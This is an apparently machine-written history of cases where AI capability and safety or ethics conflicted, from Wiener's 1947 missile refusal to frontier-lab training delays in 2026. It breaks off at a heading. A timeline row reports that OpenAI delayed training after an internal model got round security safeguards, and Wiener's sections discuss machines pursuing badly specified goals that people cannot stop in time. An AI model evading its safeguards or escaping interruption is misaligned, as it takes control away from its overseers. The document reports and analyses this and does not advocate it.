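# When AI capability and AI safety or ethics pulled apart: past cases and how they were managed, 1947 to 2026

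## What the conflict is and how people have described it

Since the 1940s, people who build computing machines and artificial intelligence (AI) have sometimes had to choose between making or selling a more capable system and holding it back because it might do harm. On 30 November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted at least six weeks to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. More than 100 employees were moving from the teams that build models to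 safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had forced the decision. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, which had delayed training of its own in September, acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

Capability means what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone is allowed to use it that way. Safety means avoiding serious harm from accident, misuse or loss of control, and ethics is the wider question of whether a use is right or fair. A face-recognition system may work as its makers intended and still give a police force a power that many citizens think it should not have. Deployment means putting a system into use, inside the company or with the public, and a company can build a system without deploying it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*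 (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

### What restraint costs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early and careful account of what companies give up to develop AI responsibly. The three, who then worked at OpenAI, called a system responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. Meeting that standard takes testing, study of the social effects before release, and a willingness to delay or abandon a system. This uses time and money that could have gone into a faster system with fewer constraints. Sometimes it also lowers performance, as when a speed limit makes a self-driving car safer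 but slower, or requires a company to forgo revenue by not building something lucrative. Their example of the latter was a kind of facial recognition that might undermine civil liberties.

A company that holds back can also lose the advantage of being first, and the harm from a delay depends largely on how much that advantage is worth. An early entrant can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. But a follower can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cited work arguing that late movers often come out ahead, and therefore presented their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also pointed out that the competition may have no end point, in which case a company feels pressure to hurry for as long as its rivals are close.

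Staff and computing power are also limited, so researchers and chips being used for safety tests can't be used at the same time to make the model more capable. Scientists may give up publishing their work. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. A government often risks its military and economic position relative to other states.

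Most of these choices fall between going ahead and refusing outright, and developers have worked out several ways to handle them. In a staged release, they publish a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and watch for harm between steps. A stopping rule is an advance commitment to halt training or release if a stated condition is met. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each level requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The newest approach is pacing, which Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

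### Who decides

An individual scientist can immediately refuse to do the work, without anyone's permission. Refusing may damage the scientist's career, though, and it stops the work only if nobody else can do it. Professional societies have more influence and can write codes of conduct, but they do not own the laboratories and have little power over members who ignore the codes.

Firms own the laboratories and work under competitive pressure, meaning they expect that if they wait, they will lose customers, staff, money or position to someone who does not. In its charter, OpenAI voiced concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recalls. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds a motive specific to young companies, many of which run at enormous losses. Their managers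 worry about survival as well as market share, and a manager who may be out of business next year has less reason to spend money on preventing an unlikely catastrophe. People within a firm can also disagree about the risks. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*.

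Five companies come up most often in the cases since 2018.

- OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Google created it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research group Google Brain.
- Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026.
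- Microsoft, the software company, has invested heavily in OpenAI since 2019 and sells AI and computing services to businesses and governments.
- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, develops its own models. From 2023 it let outsiders download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the standard examples.

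A state can impose rules on every firm within its borders, which no firm can do to its rivals. But states also compete with each other, and firms lobby them. One of the 272 specialists who gave their judgements for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that the race among developers directly contributes to lobbying for deregulation. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, separates commercial, national and human points of view. On the commercial view, competition is good because it drives progress and helps to keep power from concentrating. On the national view, countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

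People also disagree about who should set the pace of AI development. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A leading company may be sincere in proposing a slowdown and also benefit from it.

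### When safety and capability help each other

Some work improves both capability and safety. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell, so safety researchers have long argued over whether the method counts as safety research. Anthropic said in 2023 that it does. Later safety techniques built on it, and proof that better-behaved models are more useful gives developers a reason to invest in improving their models' behaviour.

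Capability can help safety in turn. Anthropic argued that serious safety research needs access to the most advanced models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that such research might hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems much less advanced than everyone else's.

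Markets and courts can also reward care. Askell and colleagues describe how buyers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one pay more for the safe one, while an unsafe product damages its maker's reputation and may lead to lawsuits or new regulations. If these incentives worked perfectly, companies would invest the right amount in safety on their own. They work badly for AI because most buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A firm that sells facial recognition and faces no liability when a customer uses it to suppress political speech may find that safeguards cost more than they bring in. For this reason, Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition. The conflict is therefore likely to be sharpest where customers cannot see the danger or other people suffer the harm, and mildest where the danger makes the product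 worse for its buyers.

How much competition worsens the conflict between capability and safety is less certain than the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list among the main dangers competition that pushes firms and states to deploy unsafe AI even though nobody gains from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that this can happen but argues that it is not inevitable, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Direct evidence is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. This supports the worry, though an idealised game leaves out most of the conditions a real company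 faces. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when it announced its delay.

### Six ways of framing the choice

The oldest way of describing the conflict is in terms of the scientist's *personal responsibility*. In this view, scientists are responsible for what others do with the things they make, and they may refuse to make something even if an employer or a country wants it.

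Those who see AI development as a *national race* think the worst outcome is a hostile state building advanced AI first, so the risks of haste seem small compared with the risks of delay. Amodei accepts part of this argument and gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason not to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

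The *"if not us" argument* holds that restraint is pointless or harmful because someone less careful will go ahead. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, offered it ruefully as an excuse when he spoke of regretting his life's work, saying "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Anthropic uses it as a strategy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the company's statement of the values it wants its models to have, calls Anthropic's existence "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front. The argument depends on the premise that AI is coming regardless, but every competitor can say the same of the others, and each new entrant makes the premise a little truer.

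*Iterative deployment* means releasing successive AI systems to the public early, so that problems come to light and society can adapt gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how the company changed its mind about this approach. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. At the time, it expected AI to become world-changing in one sudden jump. It later came to expect continuous progress, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this account rewrote the company's history and favoured releasing a model unless someone could show incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

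The *race to the top* is Anthropic's name for the idea that a successful firm with careful practices leads its rivals to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this can happen through hiring, when recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. He also concedes that a leading company does more to improve its rivals' practices but, by being ahead, speeds up the whole field.

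Critics accuse a firm or government of *ethics washing* when they think it has adopted principles, boards or pledges for show. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped to write. Such a charge can be settled only later, when the firm or government has to choose between its principles and something else it wants. Several of the cases below involve such a choice.

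| Date | Who decided | What the decision turned on | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Norbert Wiener, mathematician | Whether to share research useful for guided missiles | Refused, and published the refusal |
| 1985 | David Parnas, computer scientist | Whether to go on advising the US missile-defence programme | Resigned |
| 2018 | Google | Whether to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage | Let it lapse after staff protests |
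| 2019 | OpenAI | Whether to publish GPT-2 in full | Released it in stages |
| 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Whether to sell facial recognition to the police | Stopped or suspended sales |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Whether to release the first Claude | Kept it for research until 2023 |
| March 2023 | Frontier labs | Whether to heed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training | Carried on |
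| September 2023 | Anthropic | Whether to set conditions for stopping in advance | Published its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Whether to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman | Dismissed him, then took him back within days |
| June 2024 | Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Whether to warn the public about their own industry | Published a letter |
| September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom | Whether to require safety precautions for the largest models by law | Vetoed the bill |
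| September 2026 | OpenAI | Whether to go on training after an internal model got round security safeguards | Delayed training |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Whether to start training its next model on time | Delayed by at least six weeks |

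## Whether to do the work at all: scientists and their professional bodies, 1947 to 2009

### Norbert Wiener and the missile paper

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles for a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee, the government body that organised wartime weapons research. Wiener refused and published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947.

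In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) accepted that scholars customarily send information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki he no longer thought this was necessarily innocent. He believed that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. This last claim was too strong, since within a decade the US Army was defending American cities with guided anti-aircraft missiles.

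He also attacked military secrecy, which he thought would eventually destroy science if it continued in peacetime. He saw that this was in tension with withholding a paper, and admitted that he was censoring his own ideas. But he would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

As he expected, the refusal did not stop the project. The company could still ask for the paper from the government, which owned it, so he called his protest "pro forma". He was glad of the chance to raise the question in public, and urged other scientists to make up their own minds. He added that he did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage. Yet his best-known wartime report, on predicting the path of a moving target from noisy data, came out as an ordinary book in 1949.

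By the end of the 1950s, Wiener had a different worry, that people might not be able to stop a machine in time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore always step in. Draughts programs that learned from past games could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People might be able to understand such a machine in principle, but a fast one could finish its task before they realised it was going wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

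Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt should be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He also called it naive to assume that the faster people put new powers to use, the better. In 1947 the danger had come from the customer, whom a scientist could turn away. But a machine with a badly specified goal is dangerous even when its user means well, and refusing to serve generals doesn't reduce that danger.

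### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and work that ought not to be done

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed by how much understanding people attributed to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some kinds of work even if they can.

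Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book's argument in three steps. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into a language. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. This argument does not require computers to be unintelligent. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer might become, but held that its intelligence would still be alien to some human affairs because it would not have learned about the world as a person does. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and did not think that could count as a cure.

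Weizenbaum described two kinds of work that scientists should reject, and Downes quotes both. The first is projects that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second is projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". His example was automatic speech recognition, which the Defense Department's research agency was then funding. *And finally …*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists his worries that even a large hospital might not be able to afford the technology, that the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and that listening machines might monitor telephones. In his answer to McCarthy, Weizenbaum cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and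 sorting it by computer. He thought the agency left telephone calls alone only because computers could not yet recognise speech.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in his published review, "An Unreasonable Book". In an earlier draft, McCarthy (1976) wrote that the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally. Weizenbaum objected to being labelled "new left", and McCarthy offered to drop the phrase.

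The more serious disagreement was about who would enforce such a morality. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) said he thought the technology assessment movement was wrongly seeking a power of approval over scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He argued that once someone calls a colleague's research obscene, other people start asking how to prevent it, and he asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of staying innocent. He thought it premature to work on a computer psychotherapist, but saw nothing immoral in trying to build one if researchers tested it for benefits and side effects as they would any treatment. He also defended the Defense Department and said that the estrangement of scientists from defence had harmed the country. He proposed a public debate at MIT on questions that included the morality of the speech research.

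McCarthy's objection is a good argument against a ban, but Weizenbaum had not proposed one. He wrote that his judgements had no moral force except on himself, and that nobody needs an expert to settle moral questions for them. That position avoids McCarthy's objection, but Buchanan pointed out that we don't know what another person's conscience allows, so we are not much safer for knowing that they have consulted it. Buchanan also thought the test of unforeseeable side effects would apply to nearly any research interesting enough to matter in the next century.

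Speech recognition went ahead, although the agency's first programme ended in 1976 after its planned five years and the agency did not take the subject up again until the 1980s. Weizenbaum was right about the eavesdropping. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had learned to turn recorded calls into searchable text. But his test gave no way to weigh this against the good that dictation does for people who cannot type. In September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice, and a few days later the company's head of safety described "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with it. ELIZA's users had reacted in much the same way, and The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* discusses the ChatGPT episode alongside the book.

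### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1983 the same agency, by then called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), announced a ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative and planned to spend about $600 million on it in the first five years. It picked three military applications that would force progress in vision, speech and automated reasoning:

- For the Army, a vehicle that could drive itself across country.
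- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would advise a fighter pilot in combat.
- For the Navy, a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier.

DARPA presented the programme partly as an answer to Japan, whose government had begun its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers designed for AI. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck had just urged an American response in their book *The Fifth Generation*. Weizenbaum reviewed it for The New York Review of Books and dismissed as absurd the old ambition to build machines that could handle every kind of problem people think about. The race with Japan still helped DARPA because it gave members of Congress who cared little for battlefield robots an industrial reason to fund them.

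The best-known critique came from Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, writing for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that had grown out of discussions at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Ornstein had worked in military research himself, helping to build DARPA's computer network, the forerunner of the internet. DARPA's planners wanted AI because battles had become too fast and confusing for people. The three replied that AI is least dependable in those conditions, because any computer system may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not anticipate. They saw this as a basic limit that more research would not remove, and concluded that such systems should not make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. They thought that if faster weapons left no time for human judgement, governments should deal with the weapons by political means.

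Two of the three applications were meant to advise people and leave the decision to them, so the critique applies less to those two. But the planners had also written that defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automation. And a pilot with two seconds to accept or reject a machine's advice can do little to check it, for the reason Wiener gave in 1960.

The programme ran until 1993 and cost roughly $1 billion. DARPA dropped the land vehicle in the late 1980s, when it could do little more than follow a road slowly. The reasons were technical and budgetary rather than moral. The critics gained an organisation of computer scientists that could argue with the Pentagon on technical grounds, and it soon had a bigger target.

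### David Parnas and the software that nobody could test

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Two years later its managers offered David Parnas, a leading authority on software engineering, $1,000 a day to join a panel on the computing it would need. Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work. He resigned in June 1985, soon after the panel first met, and sent eight short essays explaining why. *American Scientist* published them that autumn as "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems".

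His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge carries ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, an engineer can be fairly confident that it will carry fifteen. A program has too many distinct states to test them all, and a single wrong instruction can make it fail completely in one state even if it works in all the neighbouring ones. Large programs therefore become trustworthy through use, as they fail and people repair them.

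A missile shield would not get that chance. Its programmers could not know in advance what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, or which sensors and weapons would survive the first minutes. Simulations would rest on the same guesses as the software. The first realistic test would be a nuclear attack, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a fault. Parnas considered the proposed remedies, including AI and mathematical proofs of correctness, and found none adequate. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but nobody could write the right specification for a missile shield. That part of his argument still holds, even though computers can now check very long proofs.

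The panel carried on without him. At the end of 1985 it reported that the software was feasible if designers split the system into loosely connected parts that could fight independently. Supporters also cited the telephone network as a vast system that worked reliably. Parnas replied that engineers had debugged it under the traffic it carried every day. By the same reasoning, his argument does not apply to a defence like Israel's Iron Dome, which faces small rockets often enough for its makers to learn from failures. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a conclusion close to Parnas's, warning of a significant probability that a shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

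Reagan's programme lasted until 1993, and the collapse of the Soviet Union probably did more to end it than any argument about software. But Parnas changed the debate in a way that Wiener and Weizenbaum had not, because people who did not share his politics could still check his reasoning.

### Two meetings at Asilomar

Biologists had meanwhile shown that a whole field could pause risky experiments. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work, but not the most dangerous experiments,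 under containment that grew stricter with the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants.

The organisers kept the question narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. McCarthy remarked in 1976 that the biologists were apparently concerned only that something infectious might escape. Weizenbaum wanted a much wider objection. Buchanan quotes him asking why anyone should have to explain a duty to protect life from being treated as an object. Buchanan answers that the public and its legislators can't make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons. Asilomar supports Buchanan's answer, because researchers could study the risk of an escape and reduce it with better laboratories, so they could also say when the pause should end.

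In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and he chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its two dozen or so members included the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, and Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford. One group studied the pace of progress and the possible loss of human control, another studied nearer-term disruption, and a third studied ethics and law. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which Horvitz chose with the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA there in mind.

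The members were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever better machines, and about large-scale loss of control. They agreed that more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable for avoiding unexpected outcomes. They did not ask anyone to stop their research. In 2014 Horvitz endowed a study of AI at Stanford, meant to report every few years for a century. No prominent open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause until 2023.

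Berg's colleagues and the AAAI panel faced different situations. Berg's colleagues could name the experiments they feared and were about to perform them themselves. A few hundred laboratories had the skills, most of the American ones depended on the same public funder, and there was almost no industry yet that could lose money from a pause. In 2009 nobody could point to a particular AI experiment that might cause the harm in question, and no single funder could have enforced a pause. The panel's scepticism was reasonable given the systems its members knew. But the panel did not say what progress would make it reconsider, so the field had no agreed point at which to return to the question as the systems improved.

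### Does refusing only pass the work to someone else?

Wiener faced this objection at once. Fenwick (1947) called his refusal honourable but "of limited utility" in *Pure Science*, an article published that April in a Trotskyist newspaper, and conceded that critics with lower morals than Wiener's had the stronger logic. Wiener (1948) soon made the argument himself in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, writing that scientists who suppressed the new techniques would only leave them to the most irresponsible engineers. He recommended explaining the work to the public and choosing fields far from war, but had little hope that even this would be enough.

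The record mostly supports the objection when the person refusing can withhold only labour or a document. The aircraft company could get Wiener's paper another way, other laboratories built speech recognition, and Parnas's panel reached the opposite conclusion after he left. His departure may even have made that conclusion easier to reach, though he would have been only one of several members had he stayed. Parnas said that when he asked other scientists about his technical case, none of them disputed it, but they told him to let the programme continue because the money would advance computer science.

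But someone who refuses can also supply information. Plenty of people told Congress that the shield would work, and few with Parnas's standing had turned down a fee and said that it would not. His statement was useful even if others did the work, but only because he gave reasons that people could examine instead of refusing quietly.

Whether a refusal works also depends on how many of the people able to do the work join it. In a 1986 talk called "Not without us", Weizenbaum told computer professionals that the arms race could not continue without their help. He accused them of using euphemisms to hide from this, in a passage that *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022) reprints. They were indispensable as a group, as he said, but each of them was replaceable. Several thousand American academics pledged in those years to take no money from the missile-defence programme, but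 contractors and other academics took it. Berg's moratorium held because nearly everyone able to do the experiments joined it and expected it to be short. The Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a drone-footage contract, were also only part of their field, but they worked for the company that had to decide whether to renew the contract.

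## Whom to serve: military and police contracts

When a government wants an AI system, the company that makes it can refuse, sell it with limits on its use, or agree to any lawful use. A company's refusal matters more than a single scientist's because the company owns the system and employs many of the people who understand it. But a rival may be willing to sell the government something nearly as good.

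Refusing to sell is the easiest policy for a supplier to keep, because after a sale it usually can't see what happens on a classified network and has to take the customer's word for how its AI is used. But a company that refuses loses money and any influence over how the government uses AI. Refusing may also leave soldiers with worse tools, which could lead them to make more mistakes about whom they attack.

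Selling with limits gives the government most of what it wants. The case for limits is strongest when the supplier knows how its system fails, or when the law doesn't yet cover what the technology can do. For example, US agencies have bought data about Americans' movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a file on almost anyone. The main objection is that the supplier setting the limits is unelected. Another is that officers need to know before an operation starts that their tools will work.

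Agreeing to any lawful use leaves these decisions to elected officials, legislators and courts, and puts every supplier under the same rule. But the government is usually the first to decide what the law permits, often in secret, and it can change some of the rules itself. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

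### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google joined as a subcontractor that September, and the news site Gizmodo revealed its role in March 2018. Google said its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails that reporters later obtained showed that Google expected the work might grow to $250 million a year.

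By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy that the company would never build warfare technology. They argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to a customer. Signatures eventually passed 4,000, a little under 5% of the parent company's workforce, and about a dozen employees resigned. Robert Work, who had created Maven as deputy secretary of defense, objected that the protesters were considering the lives the software might take but not those it might save.

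On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed seven aims and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them.
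- Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
- Technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The new rules were much narrower than the ban the letter had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google could even have defended Maven under the rules by arguing that the principal purpose of software that labels drone footage is observation. Google's own staff interpreted the rules, and the outside ethics council the company announced in 2019 lasted nine days.

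In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it is hard to tell how much its principles influenced the decision. In December 2022 it won a share of the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

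Staff had also lost much of their influence. In 2018 the Maven contract was tiny compared with Google's income, and the company feared losing AI researchers it could not easily replace. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google dismissed about 50 people. By then technology firms were cutting jobs, and governments had become important customers.

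Google removed the list of excluded applications on 4 February 2025, nearly six years and eight months after making the pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". Under the revised principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but rules out no particular use.

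Competition is a reason to stop excluding weapons if rivals are building them. It is a weaker reason to stop excluding surveillance, because that exclusion covered only surveillance that broke international norms, and democracies presumably don't need to break those norms to lead.

Maven continued with other contractors, of which the data-analysis company Palantir became the most prominent. In February 2024 American forces used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Google's withdrawal may have delayed this capability, but it did not keep the Pentagon from getting it.

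### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020 three companies limited their sales of facial recognition within four days. Researchers had been measuring the technology's errors for more than two years. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found a similar gap in Amazon's Rekognition.

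Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph, but tests found errors in matching too. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the program wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the group had accepted matches at 80% confidence, the default setting, and that police should use a much higher threshold. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019, many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although some of the most accurate showed little difference.

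On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and the protests that followed turned attention to what companies were selling to the police. The three companies' promises differed in scope:

- IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software to anyone. It also opposed the use of any supplier's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling.
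- Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition on 10 June. It made an exception for organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children. Its service terms later confined the moratorium to face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations.
- Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". It had not sold them any before. The promise did not mention federal agencies or police abroad.

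Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 until further notice. Microsoft is still waiting for Congress to pass the national law, and in 2024 it wrote the ban on police facial recognition into the terms of its OpenAI-based cloud service. IBM signed a contract with the British Home Office in 2023 to develop a biometrics system that includes face matching. It said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not carry out mass surveillance.

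Police forces could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia. Clearview sells mainly to law enforcement, so a moratorium would have meant giving up most of its business. Amazon gave up very little. Its best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month for searches.

The companies were also answering two objections that lead to different policies. One was that the programs wrongly match Black people, which more accurate programs would fix. The other was that police can identify everyone in a crowd, a problem that greater accuracy makes worse. Microsoft took account of both when it demanded a law, but a company that waits for a law doesn't control when its promise ends.

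### OpenAI drops its ban

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until 10 January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. It said that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, and that the old wording had left unclear whether such work was allowed.

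This was a reasonable explanation for a narrower rule, but OpenAI soon went beyond cybersecurity. In December 2024 it announced it would work with Anduril, a weapons maker, to defend troops against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for uses that included "warfighting". Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024. By summer 2025 Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had Pentagon agreements of the same size as OpenAI's.

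### Anthropic's two limits

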